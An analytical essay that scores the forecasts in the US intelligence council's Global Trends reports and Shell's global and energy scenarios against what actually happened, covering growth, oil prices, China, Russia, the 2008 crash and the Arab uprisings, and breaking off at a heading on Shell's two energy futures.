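The council listed five "potential brakes" that could prevent rapid growth. The first was a sustained US downturn, which might follow if foreigners lost confidence in an economy with a large trade deficit and low savings. Another was weak financial institutions in emerging markets that had not reformed since the Asian crisis. The remaining three were ageing in Europe and Japan, failed reforms in China or India, and a major disruption of energy supplies.

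The crisis of 2008 began with American home loans. Banks in the United States and Europe had borrowed heavily to buy securities backed by these loans. When the loans went bad, banks could not tell which other banks would fail, so they stopped lending to one another. Foreign investors bought dollars and US government bonds during the panic, the opposite of the loss of confidence the council had described. China and India kept growing quickly in 2009. The council had the right country under one heading and the right kind of institution under another, but it never suggested that American banks might be the weak ones.

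Global Trends 2015 came closer in a general passage on economic crises, which said that free markets and deregulation would "allow financial markets to overshoot" and that trade and financial links would spread the damage. But it concluded that the world economy would remain strongly able to correct itself. It also listed deregulation in Europe and the creation of the European Monetary Union among its reasons to expect growth. From 2010 the euro area went through a debt crisis that the shared currency made harder to resolve.

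The brakes count as conditions, and the US downturn did occur, so on a strict reading the growth claim is void rather than wrong. But there are five brakes, and they are broad. Suppose each had a one in five chance of happening within fifteen years, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. On those assumptions, the council's own list made rapid growth through 2015 unlikely, yet the council wrote that growth "will return". If it had had to give a probability for that claim, it would have noticed the conflict.

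### The four futures

The scenarios in the appendix fill only a few pages, with a table showing how each driver behaves in each future.

*Inclusive Globalization* is the optimistic scenario. Technology, good government and growth of about 4% a year reinforce one another, most people benefit, and only the worst-governed regions are left out. That growth rate is still below the 1960s level, which the main text calls the likely outcome. The years from 2003 to 2007 were rather like this scenario. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from more than a quarter in 2000 to about a tenth in 2015, and China, India and Brazil prospered, as they do in the scenario. The scenario also has governments cooperating smoothly, which did not happen.

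In *Pernicious Globalization*, elites thrive and most people don't. A US downturn discredits the American economic model, migration from South to North causes tension between states, and criminals and terrorists make the best use of new technology. Some of this matches events closely. The 2008 crash damaged the model's reputation, and more than a million migrants and refugees reached Europe by sea in 2015. The scenario also includes the use of weapons of mass destruction in at least one internal conflict, and in 2013 Syrian government forces killed hundreds of people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. But the economics were wrong, because most developing countries grew faster than rich ones. Nor did China or Russia face the territorial fragmentation described in the scenario.

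In *Regional Competition*, Europe, Asia and the Americas turn inward and resist US dominance, and regional institutions are strong while global ones are weak. Regional trade agreements did multiply, and the world trade talks that opened in Doha in 2001 never produced a general deal. But Europe's institutions were in crisis for the last third of the period. The scenario also rules out war within the three regions, and war broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

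*Post-Polar World* is the most story-like of the four. The US economy stagnates and American troops leave Europe. Crises in Latin America then preoccupy Washington, Korea moves towards unification, and the United States begins to withdraw its forces from Asia as well. Old rivalries revive there until China orders Japan to dismantle a nuclear weapons programme and the two come close to war. In reality, the US economy grew slowly after 2008, and the United States cut its forces in Europe from over 100,000 to about 65,000. China and Japan quarrelled over a group of small islands. Almost nothing else in the sequence happened. The scenario has China leading a peacekeeping force in Indonesia, which instead became a fairly stable democracy.

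Most of what happened resembles something in the four scenarios, so they do well on a loose test of coverage. On a stricter test, they cover China's rise but only part of the 2008 crash, since two include an American slump but neither includes a banking crisis. In *Pernicious Globalization*, worsening terrorism hastens the withdrawal of rich countries from the developing world, whereas in fact it led the United States to send armies there. None of the four includes a popular uprising across the Arab world or a Russian attack on a neighbour.

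The council noted that American influence declines in all four scenarios, so none of them described a United States that asserted itself, as it did from 2001 to 2003. Sub-Saharan Africa also loses out in all four. Nothing in them would have prepared a company making plans for Africa for fifteen years of growth, or for the spread of mobile phones to most adults on the continent.

### Eight discontinuities and a Web-connected opposition

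The table shows how each of the council's eight "significant discontinuities" had fared by the end of 2015.

| Listed discontinuity | By the end of 2015 |
|---|---|
| Falling living standards and no Israeli-Palestinian peace bring violent upheaval to Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia | Partly: Egypt's government fell in 2011, but the other two held, and the causes differed |
| Terrorist networks form an anti-Western coalition with access to weapons of mass destruction | Partly: al-Qaeda and its affiliates, with only crude chemical or biological efforts |
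| An epidemic on the scale of AIDS, or rapid changes in the weather, leads to lasting global agreement on action | No; the pandemic came in 2020 |
| A state such as Iran, Nigeria, Israel or Saudi Arabia fails to manage religious or ethnic divisions | Partly: an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria, but the worst cases were Iraq and Syria |
| The antiglobalisation movement becomes a lasting political force | Not in the form of 2000; a nationalist version won major votes in 2016 |
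| China, India and Russia form a de facto alliance | No |
| The US-European alliance collapses | No, despite a serious quarrel over Iraq in 2003 |
| Asian countries set up a monetary fund or trade organisation that undermines the global ones | Weakly: a pool of emergency credit and a new development bank |

None of the eight happened as written, and three happened in part. Osama bin Laden had already announced a terrorist coalition in February 1998, so that item was hardly speculation. The list omits the invasion of Iraq and the shale drilling that made the United States one of the largest oil producers again.

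The best-known phrase in the report comes from its discussion of the Middle East, where the council mentioned "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" as a development that might change outcomes in individual countries. A decade later, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Facebook, a site that did not exist until 2004, to organise and to spread video of police violence. The phrase fits these events strikingly well, but in the chapter on the Middle East the council also forecast that the internet there would "remain confined to a small elite". By 2015 well over a third of people in the Arab countries were online.

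Where the council only named a shock, it deserves some credit for imagination but little for warning, because readers could hardly act on a single sentence. *Global Trends 2015* included all the elements of the 2011 Arab uprisings: a very young population without enough jobs, governments unwilling to reform, the possibility that Islamists would win power where politics opened up, and an opposition organising online. It even named Egypt, but it didn't combine these points into a page that a diplomat could have used.

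*Global Trends 2025*, published in 2008, described a new and highly transmissible respiratory disease that might begin where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. It named bird flu as the most likely source and the SARS coronavirus as another possibility. In this scenario, laboratories would take weeks to confirm the disease, travellers without symptoms would carry it past border restrictions, and new waves would follow every few months. The council got much of the course of COVID-19 right, and a health official could have drawn up plans from its one-page account. It deserves much more credit for this account than for its 2000 mention of an epidemic, though it presented both only as possibilities.

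### Three verdicts on one report

The council had asked for criticism from the start. Fourteen scientists, officials, activists and defence analysts wrote commentaries for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Ellen Laipson, the council's acting chairman, replied at length.

*The CIA's Foggy Crystal Ball*, published in Harper's in 2009, gave the harshest verdict. It called the report an exercise in groupthink and said the experts were wrong on "practically every item of fundamental importance". Almost all of its evidence is economic, and it doesn't discuss China. It quotes the report's claims about growth, capital flows and deregulation, and dismisses the list of things that could slow growth as "weak alibis". It also puts the cost of the analysis at $55 billion, which can't be right for one unclassified report and appears to be the budget of the entire intelligence community.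 The article came out in the worst year for the world economy since the 1940s, with six years of the report's forecast period left, but its judgement on growth has held up.

David Gordon, one of the main authors, defended the report to Pavgi at the end of 2014. "The fundamental thing that we got right", he said, was that China would become a major force in global change, which few people took for granted in 2000. He also stood by the treatment of Russia as a great power in decline, despite many ups and downs. He recalled a strong view within the intelligence agencies that the internet would help terrorist organisations. He described the report as an exploration of "likely and potential changes" rather than a set of predictions, and said that the world changes once something as big as the wars in Iraq or Afghanistan happens.

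That defence would suit the four scenarios better than the main text, where the council stated that growth "will return" and oil demand "will increase". Gordon can't easily take credit for the forecast about China and then call the rest exploration. His argument on Russia is stronger than it looked after Crimea, because at market exchange rates the Russian economy was less than a tenth the size of the American one in 2015. But the council had also concluded that Russia would be too weak to impose its will on its neighbours, and policymakers who relied on this were unprepared.

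François and Leprince (2017), two trainees at a French air force study centre, reached a more measured view in *Retour sur le document de prospective américain Global Trends 2015*. They found that the council had judged states better than cross-border movements and networks. They rated the passages on Russia and China as broadly sound, except on the recovery of Russia's conventional forces. They thought the council had greatly underestimated terrorism, including the part jihadist networks would play in civil wars, and had paid too much attention to weapons of mass destruction. They also suggested a possible political motive, since a public report of this kind can prepare citizens to accept policies their government already favours. They offered little evidence for this and conceded that the report's effect on American decisions is very hard to establish.

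Of the three verdicts, the distinction between states and networks best fits the table of claims. The council knew a great deal about governments and armies. It did worst where many separate actors affected one another through markets or the internet, as in oil prices, mortgage finance and the Arab uprisings. But François and Leprince are too generous on Russia, because so much of the council's forecast depended on Russia's military weakness.

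### The 1997 and 2004 editions

In the second edition of *Global Trends*, the council corrected two forecasts from the first, *Global Trends 2010*. It had predicted the "transformation of North Korea" and an end to military tension on the peninsula within fifteen years, as quoted in The Washington Times. The second edition treated unification as one possibility among others. By 2010 North Korea had tested two nuclear devices, and that year it shelled a South Korean island. The council had also written in the first edition that the loss of authority by Russia's central government would not be easily reversed, but Putin reversed much of it within a few years.

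The 1997 report predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, according to an extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*. This proved correct when American troops removed him in 2003. The council is unlikely to have had an invasion in mind, since in 2000 it was still discussing what Iraq might build by 2015. The forecast was not very bold, because Saddam was 60 in 1997 and had many enemies, so he might have lost power in other ways.

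The edition's failure on the Asian financial crisis is worse than an ordinary miss because the council stood by its judgments after the crisis had begun. Townhall (2012) complained that the edition had no conditions, no caveats and no examination of unlikely but serious threats. The 2000 edition's list of brakes and page of discontinuities look like a response to that weakness. Townhall also complained that the earlier edition wrongly saw the United States in decline, which is hard to reconcile with that edition's celebration of the triumph of the West.

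For the 2004 edition, *Global Trends 2020*, the council consulted hundreds of experts on five continents. It also moved the scenarios from an appendix into the body of the report and told them as fiction. In *Davos World*, the head of the World Economic Forum writes a letter about an economy that China and India now lead. *Pax Americana* is the diary of a UN secretary-general in a world where the United States still holds the international order together. In *A New Caliphate*, a grandson of bin Laden describes a new Islamic state. In *Cycle of Fear*, two arms dealers exchange text messages in a world where governments respond to the spread of weapons with heavy surveillance.

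Three of the four scenarios partly matched events by 2020. China and India led world growth, although by then the United States and China were in a trade war. In 2014 the group Islamic State took Mosul and proclaimed a caliphate, which attracted recruits from dozens of countries before it lost its last territory in 2019. The council had added that a caliphate need not fully succeed to threaten the international order, a useful warning for policymakers ten years ahead. Governments expanded surveillance, but mainly because of terrorism and cheap data. *Pax Americana* fits least well, since by 2020 the United States was withdrawing from several of the arrangements it had built.

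The council's economic forecast was more modest than the one it had made four years earlier, at the end of a boom, and far more accurate. It expected the world economy to be about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000, or growth of 3% a year. At market exchange rates, the economy was roughly 75% larger in 2019 and 70% larger in 2020, after the pandemic hit. None of the four scenarios includes a pandemic, but the main text discusses one as something that could halt travel and trade for a long period and put globalisation at risk. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called the report eerily prescient in some ways and "totally off in others".

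### Reviews of the series

Before writing its fifth edition, *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the council paid academics to look for persistent blind spots in the first four, and it summarised their findings at the front of the new report. The reviewers were positive overall. They found that the council had correctly foreseen the direction of change, "China up, Russia down", but had tended to underestimate its speed, especially for China. They also wanted more on crises and discontinuities, ideology, and second- and third-order consequences. Earlier editions had assumed that the United States would stay at the centre of the international system, and the reviewers asked for more on how other powers would respond if the country declined or decisively reasserted itself.

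The finding about speed holds for China but not for the 2000 edition as a whole, which overestimated about as often as it underestimated. The council expected more world growth than occurred, more than twice the actual increase in gas use, and a much larger Lagos. The request for second-order consequences addresses a more serious fault, since tracing the effects of Chinese demand would have improved the forecasts for energy prices, Russia and Africa.

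The council responded by adding a chapter on the American role. It now expected that no country would be a hegemonic power by 2030, and that world growth was unlikely to return to its pre-2008 rates for at least a decade. The change of tone since 2000 supports a criticism by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. He told The Washington Times that the most common problem with such reports is treating "current conventional wisdom as a blueprint for the long-term future", and gave the growth claim of 2000 as his example. The newer growth forecast, made after a slump, also followed conventional wisdom, but this time it was right, as world growth stayed at around 3% until the pandemic. Relying on conventional wisdom works fairly well until conditions change abruptly, which is when policymakers most need help.

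In *Foreign Policy* in 2012, Horowitz and Philip Tetlock doubted that anyone could do much better than chance at forecasting fifteen to twenty years ahead. In the extract that The Monkey Cage printed, they still asked the council to assign "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" to possible futures and to run experiments on ways of doing this. They argued that decisions worth billions of dollars depend on such judgements, so even a small gain in accuracy would justify spending millions. They also valued the process because it brings intelligence analysts into contact with outsiders, according to a passage quoted in *analyzing the future* (2012).

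The political scientist Jon Western replied in Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). He wasn't convinced that slightly better probabilities would make the United States safer, since policymakers have their own view of the future and may not use these reports. He also argued that policy can change the future it responds to, so accuracy may be the wrong measure, and that precise numbers could give leaders false confidence and lead them into unnecessary or harmful policies. He suspected that the reports reveal more about the present than about the future.

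His second objection has force for AIDS in Africa or Iraqi weapons, where the United States acted on its fears. It has little force for gas consumption or the growth of the Chinese economy, which readers of the report could do little to change. The council also conveyed plenty of false confidence without using numbers. "Global economic growth will return to the high levels reached in the 1960s" sounds more certain than a 35% chance of the same thing, and a reader given the number would also have known to plan for the other 65%. The council came close to giving a number once in 2000, when it forecast a "better-than-even chance" of military confrontation and conflict in East Asia within fifteen years. North Korea's attacks in 2010 confirmed that forecast, which is among the easiest claims in the report to check.

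A decade later, James Wirtz, of the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, assessed the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025* and found that several analytical biases had shaped them. They wrote that specialists have "spent relatively little time identifying the factors that enable accurate estimates" (quoted in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Political Science Quarterly, 2022). By 2022, the US government had published seven editions of Global Trends over 24 years and had commissioned one known review of them.

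### The end of the series

The seventh edition, in 2021, was the last to appear. The next was due in 2025, and the council's Strategic Futures Group had prepared a draft. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she was abolishing the group as part of a reorganisation that would cut her office's staff from nearly 2,000 in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). In a fact sheet, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) accused officials of using the group to "push a partisan political agenda" and said the group had neglected its purpose.

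Gabbard's team said the draft violated professional standards of analysis. Former officials gave *The New York Times* another explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*: the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. US intelligence still publishes a yearly threat assessment, but it covers a much shorter period. The March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year".

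## Shell's global scenarios of 1998 and 2002

The intelligence council wrote mostly about governments and armies, while Shell's planners wrote for managers who had to decide where to drill and what to build. Shell's scenarios were full of prices, company names and invented newspaper reports. According to *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005), the company used scenarios to anticipate shifts in the energy mix and choose its investments accordingly. A wrong oil price in a scenario could therefore lead to a costly investment.

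The fullest text of the first set of scenarios is *Group Scenarios 1998-2020*, a restricted book that Shell printed for staff in August 1998. Jelmer Mommers, a journalist at the Dutch news site De Correspondent, unearthed it twenty years later. Shell's public booklet of 1999 is vaguer, so someone who checked only the booklet would find fewer errors. In the book, Middle Eastern producers keep oil at around $10 a barrel, but in the booklet Shell says only that they "keep the oil price low by design". Companies that compete badly "simply drop out of the game" in the book, but struggle to survive in the booklet.

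### How Shell stopped writing about resistance

Shell took the name TINA from a slogan of Margaret Thatcher's. It argued that globalisation, liberalisation (opening markets to competition) and new technology strengthened one another until nobody could resist them. Manufacturers can move much of their production anywhere, so cities and governments compete to attract it, and financial markets punish those that offer worse terms. Information technology adds to the pressure by letting customers compare suppliers. Shell's example from its own industry was an efficient new gas turbine, which changed the gas business only after governments had opened gas markets.

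In 1992 Shell still treated the outcome as uncertain. In its *Barricades* scenario, as Shell summarised it ten years later, a "politics of identity" and an emphasis on national interests weaken international institutions. Rich countries turn against poor ones, and growth suffers in both. By 1995 the planners were describing the three forces as "pre-determined", according to Climate Files' *1995 Shell Global Scenarios 1995-2020*. Scenario planners normally reserve that word for things that are already certain to happen.

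Shell gave two different reasons for dropping *Barricades*. It told staff in 1998 that the scenario was "an unsustainable world", meaning that resistance could not last. It told the public that the scenario suited only a small part of the world, meaning that resistance would be rare. Neither text offers much evidence beyond three years of experience.

In *Da Wo* (Chinese for "Big Me"), one of Shell's two 1995 scenarios, societies with active governments and long-term business relationships had the advantage, especially in Asia. After the Asian financial crisis, Shell decided that *Da Wo* was not feasible "until TINA truly comes to Asia", and built both 1998 scenarios on the other 1995 scenario, *Just Do It!*.

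| Set | Question | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Will societies embrace the three forces or resist them? | *New Frontiers*, *Barricades* |
| 1995 | Which kind of society will exploit them best? | *Just Do It!*, *Da Wo* |
| 1998 | Will institutions or individuals direct the change? | *The New Game*, *People Power* |
| 2002 | Will a global elite or local cultures set the terms? | *Business Class*, *Prism* |
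| 2005 | How will markets, states and communities share power? | *Low Trust Globalisation*, *Open Doors*, *Flags* |

Shell twice dropped the scenario that recent news had gone against. Dropping *Da Wo* proved unlucky, because China grew faster than any other large country over the next twenty years while its government opened the economy to trade but kept control of the banks and of money crossing its borders.

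### The New Game and People Power

In *The New Game*, governments learn from the Asian crisis and agree on common rules. The G8 group of leading economies becomes a G9 in 2005, with one seat for the European Union and new seats for China, India and two regional blocs. A conference in 2006 produces an international bank supervisor and an agreement on taxing companies that can move between countries. A World Environment Organisation follows in 2012. By 2015 the world is setting up a global lender of last resort, a body that lends during a financial panic when nobody else will.

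Governments created none of these bodies. The nearest thing to a global lender of last resort was the US Federal Reserve, which supplied dollars to fourteen foreign central banks during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, at its own discretion and without any treaty. China and India joined the leading powers' economic talks when leaders of the G20 countries first met in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In Shell's story, new institutions prevent the next crisis, but the actual institutions followed the crisis and were weaker than those Shell described.

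Shell considered another global financial crisis "highly unlikely" under the new framework. Governments never built that framework, so the claim cannot be tested. The scenario also includes an invented magazine essay from 2015, in which "R. Rainbow" (Roger Rainbow was on the scenario team) warns that confidence in the system has led pensioners to make risky investments so that they can afford homes in southern Europe, and that asset bubbles are multiplying. Spain's housing bubble burst in 2008. Shell had correctly identified the weakness but treated it as a minor problem in a prosperous world.

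In *People Power*, the rougher story, people everywhere become richer and better educated, they want different things, and institutions change only when a crisis forces them to. The first crises, called the "Millennium Bangs", begin with the Asian currency crisis of the late 1990s. East Asia starts to recover, but Japan fails to repair its banks. Japanese savings flow abroad and inflate American share prices, while a weak yen lets Japan flood other countries with cheap exports. In 2000 the Dow Jones index of American shares falls from 12,000 to 6,000. Governments restrict trade, and by 2003 the world is in its deepest recession for seventy years.

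The Dow had never closed above 9,400 when Shell published this. It peaked at about 11,700 in January 2000 and fell to about 7,300 in October 2002, so the planners were remarkably close on share prices, but they were much less accurate about the consequences. The American recession of 2001 was mild, and the world economy kept growing. The deepest recession since the 1930s came in 2009. It started in American mortgage lending, and Japanese exports played no part in causing it.

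| | *The New Game* | *People Power* | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth, 1998–2020 | Just under 4% a year | 3.5% a year, reaching 5% at the end | About 3.5% by purchasing power, 2.8% at market exchange rates |
| Worst slump | None; business cycles flatten | 2002–03 | 2009, then 2020 |
| Oil price | About $10 from 2003, $8 by 2020 | Mostly $10–30, briefly higher after 2010 | Above $100 for most of 2011 to mid-2014 |
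| Oil demand in 2020, barrels a day | 92 million, past its peak | 110 million | About 91 million, after 100 million in 2019 |
| Kyoto climate treaty in the US | Ratified in 2003 | Not ratified | Not ratified |

The two growth rates are too close together to be of much use, since they differ by half a percentage point, less than the gap between the two usual ways of measuring world growth. *People Power* matches one of those measures exactly, but it has growth speeding up towards 2020, whereas the fastest years were 2004 to 2007. Shell noted in the same book that the world economy had grown by around 3% a year for a century, and repeating that figure would have been about as accurate.

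The figures for individual countries in *The New Game* are easier to check. In that scenario, income per person grows by 2% a year in the United States and 4% in India. The actual rates up to 2019 were roughly 1.4% and 5%. Like the intelligence council, Shell overestimated growth in the richest large economy and underestimated it in a poor one.

Shell's most serious numerical error, for an oil company, was in the price of oil. In 1998 dollars, oil averaged more than $30 a barrel in nearly every year from 2004 to 2019. *People Power* includes such prices for only two or three years, and *The New Game* never does. *The New Game*'s figure for oil demand in 2020 was almost exactly right, but only because a pandemic had grounded aircraft and kept people at home. In the scenario, demand falls because hybrids and cars running on fuel cells (devices that make electricity from hydrogen or other fuels)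 have nearly taken over the new-car market in rich countries. Actual demand recovered once the pandemic eased.

*The New Game* anticipated one mechanism more accurately than its date. In the story, Saudi Arabia tires of cutting output while its competitors expand, and late in 2002 it decides to pump more and drive out high-cost producers. Saudi Arabia led the OPEC oil producers into something very similar in November 2014, when American shale oil was taking its customers. The price fell from about $115 in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. A manager who remembered the story would have understood the Saudi decision quickly, but Shell's $10 oil would have been a terrible guide to investment during the twelve years before it.

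### The storms of 2010

The best-known passage in the 1998 book is in the *People Power* scenario, in which violent storms cause extensive damage on the US East Coast in 2010. Nobody can say whether climate change caused them, but people are unwilling to take further chances. Insurers refuse to pay. A coalition of environmental groups brings a class action against the US government and fossil-fuel companies for "neglecting what scientists (including their own) have been saying for years". Consumers turn against the industry as an earlier generation had turned against tobacco, and governments rush to pass fuel-economy laws in 2011. Oil, power and car companies lose billions in market value "overnight".

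When the book became public in 2018, this passage drew press coverage. DeSmog's *New Internal Shell Oil Climate Documents Revealed* (2018) wrote that the scenario "goes on to predict" class actions. Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show* wrote more cautiously that such a storm "could turn public opinion" against oil companies. Davies (2018), of the Climate Investigations Center, quoted the part about the lawsuit in a signed statement that September.

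Many readers thought of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey and New York in October 2012 and did more than $60 billion of damage. New York City sued Shell and four other oil companies in January 2018, partly over the cost of protecting the city from such storms, and lost. Hurricane Katrina fits the legal part of the story better, though it hit the Gulf Coast in 2005. Insurers rejected many claims, saying their policies covered wind but not flooding. Within weeks of the storm, Mississippi property owners filed a class action against oil, coal and power companies over their emissions, which the courts eventually threw out.

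Environmental groups did sue Shell, but in the Netherlands. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, and several other groups brought the case in 2019. In 2021 a court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeal court overturned the order in 2024.

The political half of the passage was less accurate. The US Senate gave up on a major climate bill in July 2010 and did not return to it after Sandy. The Obama administration did agree much stricter fuel-economy standards with carmakers in July 2011, the same year as in Shell's story. But that was fifteen months before Sandy, and it followed from a 2007 energy law, a Supreme Court ruling and the government's rescue of the car industry. In Shell's story, Europe also planned new nuclear power stations, but in 2011 Germany decided to close its existing ones.

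A fair score has to include the passages that nobody quotes. *The New Game* alone gives dates for more than twenty political and commercial events. It has the United States restoring normal relations with Iran in 2002, the year President Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil". It has Enron selling its trading business in 2007, about five years after the company went bankrupt. Only two of the events happened within two years of Shell's date: the European Union ratified the Kyoto treaty, and it began trading carbon permits. With so many dated events in one book, a reader in 2018 was likely to find something that looked prophetic, and severe storms on the East Coast are fairly common anyway.

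Still, Shell's planners had grounds for including the lawsuit. American states had been suing tobacco companies since 1994, using the companies' internal research against them, and they reached a settlement worth more than $200 billion three months after Shell printed its book. The planners saw that lawyers could use the same argument against the oil industry, and they explained how. The scenario meets the stricter test of coverage because a company lawyer could have used it to prepare for such a lawsuit.

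The passage is also useful as evidence of what Shell knew, whether or not the storms came in 2010. *A Crack in the Shell* uses Shell's internal documents to argue that the company had early and repeated warning of the danger of climate change. But the book that contains the passage also has a page on the possibility of a new ice age, and in its scenario *The New Game*, research finds that humans affect the climate "at a much lower rate than previously claimed by some". The passage proves that Shell's planners had imagined the accusation, but not that the company accepted it.

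### Business Class and Prism

By 2002 Shell was less sure of TINA. It wrote in its booklet that the three forces "must be considered separately", and that people might use regulations, restraints and rules against them. But it denied that TINA had been overturned. It expected the forces to continue shaping the future, and its new scenarios explored how people would modify them.

In *Business Class*, a connected elite in every country follows the American lead on economic policy. Governments lose some of their power to cities, companies and campaign groups. Markets are open and unstable, with investors rushing together from one fashion to the next. The instability ends in a "significant economic shock" in 2006, and the economy recovers by 2010. Only the United States can afford to rescue very large firms when they fail.

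This is the closest any of the four scenarios comes to the crash of 2008. The timing is about right, as are the bubbles and rescues. But Shell's crisis starts in China and India, which have reformed too quickly and overheated. The real crisis started in the United States and Europe, and China's enormous stimulus helped other countries recover. A manager who had prepared for Shell's version would have cut spending in Asia just before it became the best market in the world.

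*Prism* questions the idea of a single global model. People look to family, religion and country, and governments regain authority. Countries form regional groups and reach few global agreements. Politicians exploit nationalism, the far right rises in Europe, and states watch their citizens more closely and tighten border controls. The United States pulls back from its global commitments, concentrates on the Western Hemisphere, and quarrels with Europe and Asia over trade.

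Most of that had happened by 2020 or soon after. *Prism* goes wrong in its ending, where inequality within countries falls, the European Union becomes "deeply cohesive", and national differences become "matters of pride rather than prejudice". Britain left the Union in January 2020. Shell also said that the new regionalism was not "a recycled version of trade protectionism". Its planners foresaw that people would reassert national identity, but did not predict that this would lead to tariffs.

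Both stories again set the oil price too low. In *Prism* it peaks at $40 a barrel in 2006 and later settles at $10 to $12. In *Business Class* a production cut in 2014 sends the price soaring. OPEC actually refused to cut production that year, and the price collapsed.

### China, Russia and the Middle East

China becomes freer in three of the four stories. In *The New Game*, courts that protect property begin to protect people too, and the government abolishes its controls on capital in 2006. In *People Power*, China has more working democracy by 2010, especially in the regions. In *Prism*, the Communist Party brings its critics into the establishment and moves towards a multi-party system after 2020. In *Business Class*, rapid reform instead leads to a boom, a recession and a return of hardliners, until a "cautiously pro-market" generation of leaders replaces them.

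That generation took power under Xi Jinping, who extended the party's control over business and in 2018 abolished the limit on presidential terms. *Prism* is right about China's steady growth and Japan's loss of regional influence to China. None of the scenarios has China becoming rich and staying closed. Shell, like the intelligence council, seems to have assumed that wealth would eventually bring political freedom.

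Russia is much stronger in the 2002 scenarios than in the 1998 ones. In the 1998 stories it either accepts the rules and prospers or has a currency crisis in 2006 and ends up as a tax haven, and its government never becomes strong enough to worry its neighbours. By 2002 Putin had been president for two years, and *Prism* has a "strong, centralised Russia" that pushes the European Union closer together. In December 2006, under pressure from the Russian government, Shell sold half of its stake in the huge Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project to the state-controlled company Gazprom. In *The New Game*, contracts are so secure by then that insurance against such losses is getting cheaper.

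The Middle East is a minor part of the 1998 book, in which reforming countries such as Egypt and Jordan grow by more than 3% a year per person. The 2002 booklet does better in one passage of *Business Class*, which anticipates the Arab uprisings of 2011 fairly well. Demonstrators fill the streets, apparently to oppose Israel and the United States but "in reality, also to protest the political status quo". In 2011, protesters attacked their own governments openly. Shell didn't describe a government falling or a civil war. It also wrote that the United States "tries to remain in the background", but American troops entered Baghdad about a year later.

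### After 11 September

Shell had nearly finished the 2002 scenarios when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, so it added a short section fitting the attacks into each story. In *Business Class*, the United States builds a coalition against terrorism, sees that it needs other countries and helps to strengthen the United Nations and international law. In *Prism*, the attacks show the dark side of cultural difference, and Western governments respond with surveillance and controls on movement.

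*Prism* was more accurate. The United States assembled a broad coalition for Afghanistan, but it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the approval of the UN Security Council. Shell had also thought the American commitment to individual liberty was too ingrained for the attacks to change it much. Within a few years, the US government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and holding prisoners without trial at Guantánamo Bay.

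Shell easily fitted the attacks into both scenarios, which is a reason for some suspicion. If almost any event can strengthen either scenario, a manager can't use events to tell which is coming true.

Three years later Shell changed its framework more thoroughly. The 2005 set, which looks out to 2025, starts from the crises of security and trust that followed the September 11 attacks and the fraud at Enron. In a follow-up booklet, Shell described trade-offs between "assertive state policies and continued market liberalisation". Shell had its own problem with trust. Philip Watts, who signed the foreword to the 2002 booklet, had stepped down as chairman in March 2004 after the company cut its stated oil and gas reserves by a fifth.

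In *Flags*, one of the three new scenarios, countries put their own people and values first and slow globalisation down. Resistance to globalisation had returned to Shell's scenarios after a decade's absence, eleven years before Britain voted to leave the European Union.

### Barricades after 2016

The years since 2016 look more like *Barricades* than like either of the 1998 scenarios. Donald Trump won the presidency a few months after the British vote, and in 2018 he placed tariffs on steel and on Chinese goods. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeal court, which stopped working in December 2019. In 2025 Trump raised average American tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s. National identity has come to divide politics in many rich countries, as it did in *Barricades*.

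*Barricades* only partly matches what happened. It sets rich countries against poor ones, whereas the United States has had its main trade dispute with China and has also taxed imports from Canada, Japan and Europe. World trade has stopped growing faster than world output, but it hasn't collapsed. Poorer Asian countries such as Vietnam have gained business from the dispute between the United States and China.

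It was reasonable to set *Barricades* aside in 1995. Trade boomed for the next twelve years, and a company that had prepared for closed borders would have missed the boom. If scenarios should inform strategy for the next one to three years, as Davis said, Shell made the right choice. But the planners put 2020 on the cover and declared the forces too strong to resist, so their claim covered the whole period to 2020.

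The planners mistakenly treated three different things as one. They were right about how far the internet would spread and how much shopping it would take over, and that most of the world would become richer and better educated. But by putting liberalisation under the same acronym as technology, they treated a policy that governments can abandon as being as certain as a technical change that can't be undone. They did imagine governments trying protectionism in *People Power*, but listed it among the "discredited ideas from the past" and had the experiments fail.

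### Two stories or more

In its 2002 booklet, Shell defended using only two scenarios. It wrote that there is "no limit to the stories we could tell about the future", but that in its experience two thought-provoking ones were more productive. Shell ends the booklet by asking managers what they would do differently in the coming year if they felt certain that *Business Class* was accurate, and then asks the same about *Prism*. A manager can answer twice and compare the answers, but with eight stories the exercise would become tedious and most managers would probably pick a favourite.

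The drawback of using two scenarios is that they explore only one question properly, so the choice of question matters a great deal. The 1992 set also had two scenarios, but one of them was about resistance. Shell lost that possibility when it changed the question, and a third scenario in 1998 could have kept it.

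## Energy and emissions scenarios with numbers

Shell's *Energy Needs, Choices and Possibilities* (2001) applied the company's two-story method to energy and included a table of how much of each fuel the world would use in 2025 and 2050 in each scenario. A year earlier, the IPCC had published figures for every decade to 2100. Both sets of figures can be checked more strictly than Shell's global stories.

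### Shell's two energy futures

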